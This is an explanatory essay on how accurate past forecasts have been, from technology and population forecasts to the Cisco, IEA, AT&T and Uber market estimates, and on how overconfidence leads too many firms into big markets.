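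*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a fixed rule, rather than a panel's judgment, to decide whether a forecast event happened "in time". A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The success rate was 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

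Forecasts built on numerical data did better than those built on judgement. The events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, though often not on time. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. The project behind their paper had checked 310 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that a follow-up for the US defence department checked 1,055 and again found numerical trends the most accurate method.

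Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30 percent rule to forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead, on a wider range of subjects. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between the 1960s and 2000. Of the 435 that Mullins could check, 152 (35 percent) were hits.

| Forecasts | Checked | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
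| About technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| About the economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |
| From numerical trends, any subject | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| From expert opinion, any subject | 61 | 10 | 16% |

The economic forecasts, which are the most similar to market-size estimates, were the least accurate. Mullins calculated that a date picked at random would have been a hit 21 percent of the time, so these forecasts were no better than random guesses. The comparison is rough because it depends on the range of dates from which the random date is picked. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not find this benchmark convincing.

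The evidence that numerical trends are more accurate than expert opinion is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts come from one 1964 RAND report, so their low score may reflect one unlucky group of experts. The trend forecasts come from three documents, with hit rates of 68, 43 and 20 percent. Mullins also concludes that every method beats guessing, but the statistical test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion did slightly worse than guessing, though the difference could be due to chance.

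The two studies disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, while Mullins found hit rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20, and 36 percent beyond that. Both studies used the same allowance for error, which grows with the forecast's length, so it cannot explain the difference. The subjects of the forecasts might explain it, because fewer than a third of Mullins's were about technology, and populations change slowly enough that demographers can forecast them reasonably well twenty years ahead.

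### What counts as coming true

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher score for long-range forecasts than Fye and colleagues or Mullins did. They took 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior army scientists to rate each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technologies scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65.

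Their test explains much of the gap between their result and the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if, by 2020, anyone in any developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered the system for sale or was trying it out in the field. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain robot by 2020, and it entered service in 2005. They would have counted that as a success, but it is a miss under the 30 percent rule because the robot arrived more than seven years before the earliest acceptable date.

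They also chose to ignore how many armies bought the robot, since that depends on budgets and wars as well as on technology. That is sensible for planning research, but a market estimate depends mainly on sales, and this scoring treats one working prototype the same as ten thousand sales. A founder could cite the 0.76 as evidence that AI will be able to do a billing clerk's job by 2035, but it has little bearing on how many dentists will pay for it.

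Researchers can score only the forecasts they can check. In 1964, RAND's experts predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asks how accurate a forecast would have to be to count as reliable. The same RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. Mullins points out that the bazooka dates from 1942, so either the experts meant something else or they predicted a weapon that already existed. In the defence follow-up, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified fewer than half.

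The forecasts available to studies are also a selected group, because someone had to publish and keep them. Companies' internal sales forecasts, which matter most to their budgets, mostly stay private. It is hard to say whether this selection raises or lowers the measured hit rates. Publication tends to favour striking forecasts, such as a moon base, over dull extrapolations, which could lower the rates. But companies have little reason to publish forecasts that embarrassed them, which could raise the rates.

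Few past forecasters said how confident they were. To score the forecasts, Kott and Perconti turned statements like "possible, if research succeeds" into flat predictions, which is unfair to a forecaster who meant a one-in-three chance. Muehlhauser notes that being right half the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence and poor for someone who claimed 90 percent.

These studies also cannot count the large markets that nobody predicted, because they all start from predictions. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites wireless phones and computers as technologies that did better than even some of their makers expected.

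### Fifty billion devices and too little sun

A forecast is easier to judge if the organisation repeats it or breaks it down by year. In 2010 the head of Ericsson, which makes telephone network equipment, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. In 2011 Cisco, which makes internet equipment, published the same figure, along with an interim forecast of 25 billion in 2015.

| Year | Cisco's 2011 forecast | Later count |
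|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25 billion | 16.3 billion (Cisco) |
| 2020 | 50 billion | 21.7 billion (IoT Analytics, a research firm) |

The forecast was about 50 percent too high after four years and 130 percent too high after nine. In 2016, Cisco lowered its figure for 2020 to 26.3 billion, which was only about a fifth too high. Forecasters often make successive cuts like this. IDC lowered its forecasts for Intel's Itanium processor over four years, according to Influencer Relations.

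The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake with solar power. In the main scenario of its 2012 outlook, the world's solar panel capacity grew from 67 gigawatts in 2011 to about 600 gigawatts in 2035, an average of 22 gigawatts a year. The middle column below assumes steady growth between those two points.

| Year | Capacity on the IEA's 2012 path | Actual capacity |
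|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 160 gigawatts | about 225 gigawatts |
| 2020 | 270 gigawatts | about 720 gigawatts |
| 2023 | 330 gigawatts | about 1,400 gigawatts |

The world passed 600 gigawatts of solar capacity around the end of 2019, some fifteen years earlier than the IEA had projected. The IEA calls such figures scenarios, meaning what would happen under the policies governments have announced, rather than predictions. Still, strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra in which the IEA's solar figures lag behind actual growth for 15 years running. Governments kept adding support and panels kept getting cheaper, but the IEA treated the latest year as roughly normal in each new outlook. The fitted diffusion models that Van den Bulte and Lilien studied had a similar bias.

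An investor who correctly forecast the growth of solar power could still have lost money on it. The world installed about eight times as much solar capacity in 2020 as in 2010, but panel prices fell by around 90 percent over the decade. Eight times the quantity at a tenth of the price is 0.8 times the revenue, so panel makers as a group sold far more but took in no more money. Firms that installed the panels or sold the electricity did better. Forecasts of AI use in tokens carry the same risk, because token prices can also fall.

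### Where the errors came from

A market forecast can be wrong about how large the market can get, when it will develop, what the product will cost or what counts as part of the market. Sometimes people do not want the product. Most of the examples in this table come from Schnaars.

| Error | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Yearly solar installations stay near their present level | They rose more than tenfold between 2012 and 2023 |
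| Date | Fax machine sales reach 500,000 within a few years of 1968 | Sales were still just under 300,000 in 1987 |
| Price | Goodyear's moving pavements become a $6 billion business in the 1980s | They cost too much for the benefit |
| Boundary | Americans use 3 million picture telephones by 1985 | Video calls spread decades later, on computers and mobile phones |
| Failed product | Telephones with a built-in computer sell $1 billion a year soon after 1984 | Buyers saw no need for them |

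Real cases seldom fit into one row. The fax machine caught on twenty years late, largely because it was expensive and slow. In 1968, sending ten pages took a whole day, so a courier was quicker. Once machines became cheap and fast, the market looked much as its early promoters had predicted.

The picture telephone is harder to classify. AT&T expected its 3 million phones to bring in $5 billion a year, or about $140 a month for each phone. Customers balked at the price. Schnaars argued in 1989 that a lower one would not have saved the product, because hardly anyone needed to see the other person on a routine call, and that was a fair reading at the time. Huge numbers of people have since taken up video calls, usually without paying extra for the picture. AT&T's forecasters were partly right about what people would do, but wrong about the device and about who would get paid.

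That kind of error matters for AI because a forecast could be right about how much work AI will do and wrong about which companies get paid for it. A dental office, for example, might automate its billing with a feature of the record-keeping program it already pays for. If many offices did this, there would be plenty of automated billing in 2035 but very little revenue under "AI billing tools".

Schnaars recommended asking simple questions about customers, benefits and cost, which would have exposed the problem with the moving pavement. But the Los Angeles Times objected that some of the failures he cited, such as the vertical take-off aircraft, came from engineering problems that no market study could have revealed.

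### What a three-year delay does to sales

*How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* argues that many of the forecasts Schnaars counted as failures were mainly wrong about timing. Video recorders and microwave ovens, for example, did reach a mass market, but took more than twenty years. A delay that long hardly matters to someone imagining the world of 2100, but it can ruin a company that has borrowed to build a factory.

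In the dental billing example, the forecast's error depends on the year in which it is checked. Suppose an analyst uses the Bass model with the earlier values (a ceiling of 100,000 practices, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38) and a price of $6,000 a year. These numbers all turn out to be correct, but adoption starts three years late because insurers take longer than expected to accept claims from software.

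| Years after the planned launch | Forecast yearly revenue | Actual yearly revenue | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $199 million | $51 million | 3.9 |
| 10 | $488 million | $329 million | 1.5 |
| 15 | $583 million | $545 million | 1.07 |

In year 5 the forecast is almost four times too high, and an investor would reasonably conclude that the analyst had misjudged the whole market. By year 15 the error has nearly disappeared, but a company that had hired staff for $199 million of revenue would probably have failed by then.

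The table reflects a rule that holds while a market is still far from its ceiling. If revenue grows by a fraction g each year, a delay of n years makes the forecast too high by a factor of (1 + g)^n. A three-year delay gives a factor of 1.3 at 10 percent growth and 3.2 at 47.5 percent, the rate Gartner forecasts for AI spending in 2027. The faster a market grows, the more precisely an analyst has to predict when it will reach a given size, and this is hardest to predict for new, fast-growing markets.

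Three years is also a small error by historical standards. Among Mullins's forecasts that came true, those based on numerical trends missed the date by 5.4 years on average, and those based on expert opinion by 10 years. Under the 30 percent rule, a ten-year forecast counts as a success even if it comes true three years late. If the 81,000 dental customers predicted by year 10 arrived in year 13, the forecast would count as a success despite overstating year 10's revenue by almost half.

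## Two forecasts that missed: mobile phones in 1980 and Uber in 2014

Two well-known misses give some idea of how a capable forecaster can underestimate a market a hundredfold. One is a forecast, made for the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s, that about 900,000 Americans would use mobile phones in 2000. The actual number was 109 million. The other is Damodaran's June 2014 valuation of the ride-hailing company Uber at $5.9 billion. He based it on a world taxi market of $100 billion, but Uber's customers now pay the company and its drivers almost twice that each year.

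Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber who sat on its board, used the AT&T story to argue that Damodaran was making the same mistake. His blog post *How to miss by a mile* (Above the Crowd, 2014) put Uber's potential market at up to $1.3 trillion, still many times what Uber earns.

### Where the 900,000 figure comes from

Gurley quotes a version in which AT&T commissioned the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to forecast the number of US mobile phone subscribers in 2000, and McKinsey predicted 900,000. He found it in an article shared by the business writer Tren Griffin. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives the same client, year and number. The newsletter So What? instead describes 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. The Economist published that version in very similar words in October 1999.

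In an older account, Sisodia, then a business professor at George Mason University, named a different forecaster. He wrote that Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had predicted 900,000 US users "a decade ago". His article cites growth figures for 1993, so it probably dates from about 1994.

The number itself is fairly credible, because the story was already in print when the US had only about 20 million subscribers, years before 2000. Its source is less certain. McKinsey may have done the work for Bell Labs, or later writers may have credited a famous consultancy with an in-house estimate. The size of the error also depends on which market the forecast covered. The world had about 740 million mobile subscribers in 2000, so a worldwide forecast of 900,000 would have been too low by a factor of about 800, compared with 120 for a US forecast.

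### Why so many more people bought mobile phones

According to So What?, McKinsey's figure was low because handsets were bulky, batteries were poor, coverage was patchy and costs were high. All were real problems. Motorola's first hand-held mobile phone cost $3,995, weighed about 800 grams and had roughly half an hour of talk time. By 2000, American phone companies were giving customers who signed a contract a free phone that weighed less than 150 grams, and people who didn't want a contract could pay in advance.

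These improvements reinforced one another. A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with its own mast, and reuses the same radio channels in areas far enough apart. More subscribers paid for more masts, which improved coverage and made a phone worth having for more people. Handset makers could also spread their costs over more phones and charge less for each. A forecaster who treated the price, weight and coverage of 1980 as fixed would have missed how they would improve together.

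But better phones explain only part of the error. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reports that the US passed 1 million subscribers less than four years after the first commercial service opened in October 1983. The number of subscribers had therefore already passed the forecast for 2000 by 1987, when most mobile phones were still fixed inside cars and a hand-held one cost well over $1,000. Far more people were willing to pay the early prices than the forecaster had assumed.

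Earlier sales would have been a poor guide to how many such people there were. Before cellular networks, a city had only a few radio channels for mobile use. In a case history from the National Academies Press, Davis describes private radio users in cities sharing channels like a party line, with frequent interference and poor service. The number of users depended on how many channels the regulator allotted, much as AI companies' sales now depend partly on how many servers they have.

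Forecasters elsewhere made similar mistakes even after service had begun. Corner (2013), a journalist who covered the industry, recalls that Australia's state telephone company expected 200,000 mobile users within a decade of launch. It had 250,000 by 1991, a few years after launch.

### What AT&T did next

According to the usual story, the forecast persuaded AT&T to stay out of mobile phones, and the company later had to buy its way back in. AT&T did agree in 1993 to buy McCaw Cellular, the largest US mobile operator, for $12.6 billion. McCaw had been one of the few early applicants for licences, according to RCR Wireless, and had bid for several large cities.

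The story leaves out the break-up of AT&T, which gave up its local telephone businesses at the start of 1984 to settle an antitrust case. Their mobile licences went with them. Two of the leading mobile operators in 1988, PacTel and Ameritech, came out of the break-up. AT&T might have fought harder to keep the licences if the forecast had been higher, but the government might not have let it keep them.

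For $12.6 billion, AT&T got a working network with paying customers. Building one itself would have taken years and a great deal of money, so the $12.6 billion is also not the cost of the bad forecast.

### Damodaran's taxi market

In June 2014, investors put $1.2 billion into Uber at a valuation of $17 billion. Damodaran argued in *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches* (2014) that this was too high. He assumed that Uber's main market was taxis and limousines. He used published estimates of $20 billion to $25 billion a year for Tokyo, $14 billion for the UK and $11 billion for the US. He then added his own estimate of $50 billion for the rest of the world, for a total of $100 billion.

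He expected this market to grow by 6 percent a year and Uber's share of it to reach 10 percent in ten years. Uber would keep 20 percent of each fare and the driver would get the rest. His spreadsheet, reproduced in NYU Stern's *The Uber Phenomenon*, gives the following for the tenth year:

- $179 billion of taxi and limousine fares × 10 percent = $17.9 billion paid by Uber's customers.
- $17.9 billion × 20 percent = $3.6 billion of revenue for Uber.

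After allowing for costs, taxes, risk and a 10 percent chance that Uber would fail, he valued the company at $5.9 billion. He calculated that to justify the investors' $17 billion valuation, the market would have to be about three times as large as he had estimated, or Uber's share more than twice as large.

Damodaran knew that Uber might move into car rental, deliveries or driverless cars, but saw no evidence yet that it had succeeded in any of them. He admitted that he had only just downloaded the app and had never used it.

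### Gurley's reply

Gurley argued that a better service attracts people who seldom took taxis, so past taxi spending was the wrong basis for estimating Uber's market. Parents used Uber to send teenagers to activities, and couples took it to dinner so that both could drink. It also worked in suburbs where nobody could hail a cab.

Gurley was surprised that a finance professor had ignored the effect of price. As Uber gets busier in a city, its drivers spend less time waiting. A driver with three $10 fares an hour earns as much as one with two $15 fares, so Uber can cut prices without cutting drivers' pay. Gurley said that demand responded strongly to such cuts, but gave no figure for the elasticity.

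His best evidence came from San Francisco, where Uber had started. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said that people there had spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines when the company began. By June 2014, Uber's business in the city was "a very healthy multiple" of that. Uber, which had competitors, had outgrown the entire old market in four years.

Gurley then calculated a new market for the world:

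- $100 billion for taxis and limousines × 3 to 6 = $300 billion to $600 billion.
- 1 billion cars × $6,000 a year to own and run each = $6 trillion.
- $6 trillion × 2.5 to 12.5 percent that might move to services like Uber = $150 billion to $750 billion.

Together these come to between $450 billion and $1.35 trillion, which Gurley rounded down to $1.3 trillion.

| Input | Damodaran, June 2014 | Gurley, July 2014 |
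|---|---|---|
| Taxis and other car hire | $100 billion | $300–600 billion |
| Spending that moves from owning cars | none | $150–750 billion |
| Total market | $100 billion | $450 billion–$1.3 trillion |
| Growth | 6% a year for ten years | no yearly rate |
| Uber's share | 10% | 56% of the smallest market, about 20% of the larger ones |
| Paid by Uber's customers | $10 billion in today's market, $17.9 billion in year ten | $250 billion |
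| Kept by Uber | 20% | not stated |
| Value of Uber | $5.9 billion | not stated |

Gurley derived the shares in his column from a target rather than forecasting them. He wanted to show that Uber's opportunity might be 25 times as large as Damodaran thought, so he multiplied $10 billion by 25 and worked out what share of each market would produce $250 billion. Uber would need about 21 percent of the $1.2 trillion market he considered most likely. But the $10 billion leaves out ten years of growth that Damodaran had included. Gurley's $250 billion is 14 times the $17.9 billion that Damodaran forecast for the tenth year.

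The car-ownership figure has the same weakness as the AI companies' wage bills. A family that gave up a $6,000-a-year car and spent the same amount on Uber rides would save nothing, though some people would pay that much to avoid driving and parking. The $6,000 also comes from cutting an American average of $9,000 by a third, and the estimate applies it to a billion cars, three quarters of which are outside the United States.

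San Francisco was also an unusual city. Uber warned investors in its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) not to assume that driverless taxis would do as well elsewhere as they had there, since San Francisco is dense, has high incomes and likes new technology. The same warning could have applied to Gurley's forecast, which extended a threefold increase in San Francisco's taxi market to the whole world.

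### Damodaran's answer

Damodaran replied within a week, in *Possible, Plausible and Probable* (Damodaran, 2014). He said that if he had to choose, he would consider Gurley's account more likely to be right, because Gurley had seen Uber's internal figures, had his own money at stake and had been right about many young companies. But he kept his own valuation for now. He wrote that insiders find it hard not to believe the best of a company, and that investors who cannot easily sell have reason to stay attached to a hopeful story.

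The title refers to three levels of confidence. Damodaran thought suburban riders and users of public transport were plausible customers, while Gurley seemed to treat them as probable ones. Damodaran considered it only possible that Uber would replace car ownership, because people would need a reason to switch, most are slow to change their habits, and the businesses that stood to lose would resist. He valued that possibility separately, at $2 billion to $3 billion, instead of adding trillions of dollars to the market.

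He also doubted that Uber could dominate worldwide. Having the most drivers in New York shortens waiting times there but doesn't help a passenger in Miami, so different companies could win in different cities. He was partly right. By 2019, Uber had handed its businesses in China, Russia and Southeast Asia to local rivals in exchange for minority stakes, though it said it led the ride-hailing market in every major region where it still operated.

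To compare the two accounts, Damodaran put a version of Gurley's into his spreadsheet, with a $300 billion market and a 40 percent share. The estimated value of Uber was $53.4 billion, plus at least $10 billion for the chance of replacing car ownership. The spreadsheet could therefore support either side, depending on the user's assumptions about Uber.

That December he conceded that his view had been "too cramped". In *Up up and away crowd valuation of Uber* (Damodaran, 2014), he let readers choose from a set of assumptions. The market size options ranged from $100 billion for city taxis to $285 billion for a business that included deliveries, car rental and public transport. Uber's market share ranged from 5 to 40 percent, and its cut of each fare ranged from 5 to 20 percent. The combinations he listed valued the company at between $799 million and $90.5 billion.

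By September 2015 he estimated the market at $230 billion and expected it to grow to $618 billion in 2025, with Uber's share at 25 percent. Customers would pay Uber $154.5 billion that year, almost nine times his earlier figure for the tenth year. But his valuation only quadrupled, to $23.4 billion, because he now expected Uber to keep less of each fare and to spend more on running the business.

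### The market in Uber's 2019 prospectus

When Uber went public in May 2019, its own market estimates were far larger than Gurley's. The prospectus (Uber, 2019) gives both a TAM and a serviceable market for each of its three businesses.

| Business | TAM | What the TAM counts | Serviceable market | What that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | $5.7 trillion | All travel by car and public transport in 175 countries | $2.5 trillion | Car trips under 30 miles in 57 countries |
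| Meals | $2.8 trillion | All spending in restaurants, cafés and bars | $795 billion | Takeaway, drive-through and home delivery |
| Freight | $3.8 trillion | All freight trucking in the world | $1.3 trillion | Trucking in the US and Europe |
| Total | $12.3 trillion | | $4.6 trillion | |

Press accounts such as Telecoms.com's *Uber sheds light on operations ahead of IPO* put Uber's market at nearly $6 trillion, counting only rides. PYMNTS's *Uber’s Growth Slowed But Sees $12 Trillion Market Opportunity* also counts meals and freight. Even the lower figure was about 7 percent of the world's output, according to Stratechery's *Uber Questions*.

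Uber valued the car travel in its TAM at $4.7 trillion for 7.5 trillion miles, or about 63 cents a mile, which is close to what Americans pay to run their own cars. But Uber's customers paid $41.5 billion for about 26 billion miles in 2018, or $1.60 a mile. To win most of that travel, Uber would have had to cut its prices by about 60 percent and still pay the drivers. In its prospectus, Uber measured its share in miles and concluded from a share of less than 1 percent that it was only getting started. A more likely reason for the low share is that most people could drive themselves for much less.

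Driverless cars could eventually change this by removing the largest part of the fare. In its February 2026 remarks, Uber called them a "multi-trillion dollar opportunity". At the time, they provided 0.1 percent of the world's ride-hailing trips.

Outside analysts were more cautious in 2019. Morningstar's *Uber's IPO looks attractive* estimated that the company's market would reach $650 billion by 2022 and perhaps exceed $1 trillion ten years later.

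### What Uber takes in now

Market estimates count everything customers pay, so the fairest comparison is with Uber's gross bookings, which include the part that goes to drivers and restaurants. The gross bookings in Uber's quarterly reports for 2025 add up to about $193 billion. Its revenue that year was $52.0 billion, according to AlphaStreet's *Uber Full Year 2025 Net Profit Hits $10.05 Billion*.

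| Estimate of Uber's market | Size | 2025 gross bookings as a share | 2025 revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, June 2014 | $100 billion | 193% | 52% |
| Damodaran, September 2015 | $230 billion | 84% | 23% |
| Gurley, lowest | $450 billion | 43% | 12% |
| Morningstar, for 2022 | $650 billion | 30% | 8% |
| Gurley, highest | $1.3 trillion | 15% | 4% |
| Uber, rides only | $5.7 trillion | 3.4% | 0.9% |
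| Uber, all three businesses | $12.3 trillion | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Some of the 193 percent comes from inflation, since US prices rose by about a third between 2014 and 2025. Much of it also comes from meals. Uber reported that customers paid $27.4 billion for rides, $25.4 billion for deliveries and $1.3 billion for freight in the last quarter of 2025. If rides made up the same share of bookings all year, they came to about $98 billion.

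Damodaran's forecast for the taxi market was still too low. At 6 percent growth a year, the market would have reached $190 billion in 2025, and Uber's rides alone would be half of that. Uber can hardly have half the world's business when it has no service of its own in China and ordinary taxis still operate everywhere, so the market must be larger than he forecast. His 10 percent share for Uber was probably too low as well, because people would have to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on hired cars for Uber's rides to be only a tenth of the market.

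Gurley's $250 billion figure for Uber was closer than his $1.3 trillion figure for the market. Uber's gross bookings were $59.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), or $239 billion a year at that rate. But about half of that is likely to be deliveries, which Gurley had deliberately left out, so an investor who trusted his total would have done well largely because of a business he did not predict. He had also counted on people giving up their cars, but the number of cars in the world has kept rising.

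Damodaran's revision of September 2015 was the most accurate forecast. Actual bookings in 2025 were 25 percent above the $154.5 billion he predicted. His revenue forecast of $23.2 billion was less than half the true figure, because he expected Uber to keep 15 percent of what customers paid, but its revenue was 27 percent of bookings. The two percentages are not quite comparable, since in some countries Uber counted the whole fare as revenue in 2025. He had greatly improved his forecast in fifteen months by watching where Uber found its customers.

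Investors valued Uber at $156 billion in February 2026, about nine times the $17 billion that Damodaran had thought too high. Early investors gained less than that because Uber later sold billions of dollars of new shares, which reduced their stake in the company.

### What two cases can teach

Both low forecasts were based on the market for the product being replaced. Few people had a car radiotelephone in 1980, and few suburban families took taxis in 2014, but many of those who didn't became customers once the new service was cheap and easy to use. An analyst can look for this early on, as Gurley did in San Francisco, by comparing one seller's sales in its oldest market with the total people there used to spend on the older product. For AI, that could mean comparing what software firms pay for coding agents with what they used to pay for programming tools. If they already pay several times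 as much, the old spending is too low a limit for the size of the new market.

The high estimates started from an enormous existing expense and wrongly assumed that customers would move a large part of it to the new product. Uber's price per mile, which anyone could calculate in 2019 by dividing two numbers in the prospectus, was a sign that most drivers would not do this.

Neither case shows how often such errors occur. People retell the AT&T story because the forecast was so bad, while accurate forecasts get little attention. Sisodia called it a rare instance of forecasters badly underestimating a new technology. Companies in the same industry have also overestimated demand. Iridium, a satellite phone company, spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999, nine months after launch, with a small fraction of the customers it had planned for. Gurley chose a precedent that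 supported his argument for Uber, but he could also have found one for the other side.

The studies of old forecasts avoid part of this problem by scoring every checkable forecast in a document, whether or not it became famous. To do the same for companies like Uber, a researcher would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as every start-up that investors valued at more than $1 billion in June 2014, which would include WeWork as well as Uber.

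## Why people overrate their chances in a big market

In 2014, Uber and WeWork could both point to an enormous market, and an investor could have defended a hopeful forecast for either. The problem with such forecasts often becomes clear only when someone adds up the plans of every company pursuing the same customers.

In *When the pieces add up to too much*, Damodaran (2013) recalls that after a holiday in California, his family noticed there was only one frozen yogurt shop within five miles of their home in New Jersey. His children urged him to open another. He didn't, but other people had seen the same gap, and a few years later the area had 25 shops, many of them nearly empty.

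Now suppose that twenty companies sell dental billing tools, and that investors value each one as if it will end up with 15 percent of the market. Any one of these valuations is reasonable, but the market shares add up to 300 percent. At the market ceiling of $600 million a year, investors expect $90 million in annual revenue from each company and $1.8 billion from all twenty, which is three times the most that dentists will ever pay in a year.

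At most six of the twenty companies can each hold 15 percent of the market, so the average company has at most a 30 percent chance of reaching that share. An investor who allowed for this would expect $27 million in sales from a typical company. Twenty such forecasts total $540 million, which is within the $600 million market. If every founder instead put the chance at 70 percent, the expected sales would total $1.26 billion, or 210 percent of the market.

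*Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) cites a 1988 survey of nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg. Of these, 81 percent put their own chance of success at 70 percent or higher, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39 percent thought that a business like theirs had a 70 percent chance. Some may have had good reasons to expect better results than similar businesses, but most cannot have been right about that.

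### An experiment with skill and chance

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used a game to test whether such confidence makes people enter markets they should stay out of, which a survey cannot show. Each player starts with $10 and hears the market's capacity, which is two, four, six or eight. Everyone then decides, without consulting the others, whether to enter. Players who stay out keep their $10. The game ranks those who enter. If the capacity is four, the top four gain $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every entrant ranked lower loses $10.

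The winners always share $50, so once the market is full the entrants' combined profit is

50 − 10 × (number of entrants − capacity)

With a capacity of four, nine entrants break even as a group, and twelve lose $30 between them.

The players went through twelve rounds in which their rank was random and twelve in which it depended on their score on a quiz or puzzles. They didn't learn their ranks until the end. How much a player enjoys gambling should affect both sets of rounds equally, so any extra entry in the skill rounds comes from what players believe about their own ability.

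More players entered when skill counted, and the entrants' combined profit was lower. Camerer and Lovallo also had players forecast the number of entrants in each round. Players tended to enter even when their own forecasts implied a loss for the average entrant, because they expected to do better than average. Underestimating how many others would enter was therefore not the main reason more of them entered.

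Excess entry was greatest in the sessions where the invitation had said that skill would affect the pay. People who thought they were good at trivia had volunteered, and each was now competing against others who thought the same. The volunteers compared themselves with people in general and forgot how good their actual rivals were likely to be, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. The founder of a dental software company is in a similar position, since rival founders also chose to enter the market, probably because they know something about dentistry or software.

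The result has not held up well with different players. Six of the eight original sessions consisted entirely of men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that profits were lower when skill counted. Telling volunteers about the skill element in advance reduced entry instead of increasing it. Women who had volunteered entered less often than men who had, which was sensible because the women scored worse on a quiz about sports and current events. In another experiment, where the task was adding numbers, neither skill nor volunteering affected entry. Overconfident entry therefore depends on the people and the task, and may not be a general feature of new markets.

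### Markets that look easy

The type of task matters in other studies too. In *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a company but hadn't, and players in an entry experiment. All three groups decided mainly by how competent they thought they were, and gave relatively little thought to the competition. This can keep people out as well as draw them in. According to Collins's *Overconfidence*, Moore and colleagues found too many entrants when an industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard.

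Cain and colleagues studied the reason with 160 people in groups of 40. Everyone took an easy quiz and a hard one, then chose which to compete on for a prize. A lottery decided the winner, and people got more tickets if they ranked higher among those competing on the same quiz. Of the 160 people, 107 chose the easy quiz, and 74 of them would have done better by switching. Expected winnings averaged $2.52 for those who chose the easy quiz and $5.09 for those who chose the hard one.

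People who took the easy quiz underestimated their own scores, guessing 5.9 out of 10 on average when they had scored 7.0. But they guessed that other people had done even worse. Someone who finds a task easy has direct evidence of their own success and much less evidence of everyone else's. A founder could also underrate their own product and still overrate its chances, by underrating rivals' products even more.

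The players also expected the easy quiz to be popular. They predicted that 59 percent of the others would choose it, not far below the true figure. In a repeat of the experiment, Cain and colleagues had half of the players estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing a contest themselves. Of those players, 65 percent entered the easy contest, compared with 64 percent of the rest. Advice to "think about the competition" may therefore do little for a founder who has already thought about it and expects to win.

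The size of the prize had almost no effect either. The easy contest attracted 64 percent of players when its prize was $45 and 70 percent when it was $90, a difference that could be due to chance. This result counts against the idea that too many companies enter a market because it is huge, though the difference between a $45 and a $90 prize may be a poor guide to the difference between a $1 billion and a $1 trillion market.

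Cain and colleagues also compared 118 US industries and found that more companies started in industries where people felt they understood how to succeed. They could not tell from these data whether too many had started. If the pattern carries over to AI, crowding should be worst among companies that build applications on someone else's model. Two programmers with a coding agent can now make a working dental billing tool quickly, which makes the business look easy to them and everyone else who tries it. Training a leading model looks hard, and few companies attempt it.

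Other explanations don't require people to overrate themselves. Grieco and Hogarth suggest that people like to take uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, and report an experiment that supports this. Honest errors about a market's size can also draw a crowd of founders. Suppose a hundred possible founders estimate the ceiling for dental billing tools, and their estimates are spread evenly between $300 million and $900 million, with a correct average of $600 million. If only those whose estimate is above $700 million start a company, the founders' average estimate will be $800 million, and investors who listen only to founders will hear a figure a third too high.

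### The big market delusion

*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) extends the argument from founders to the investors who fund them. A promising new market attracts confident founders, as well as venture capitalists who are confident they can pick winners. Investors then price each company separately, often as a multiple of its users or revenue, so nobody has to say which rivals will lose. The companies end up overpriced as a group, even if a few turn out to be bargains.

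In NYU Stern's *Prof. Aswath Damodaran is interviewed about valuations of startups*, Damodaran recalls an analyst who forecast revenue of about $45 billion for Twitter because online advertising was going to be huge. The whole online advertising market was then $120 billion, and Damodaran asked who the losers would be. He had made a similar mistake himself. In 2013 he forecast that Twitter's revenue would grow from $448 million to $11 billion in ten years, and he later wrote that he should have explained how much of this would come from newspapers, from Google and Facebook, and from growth in advertising.

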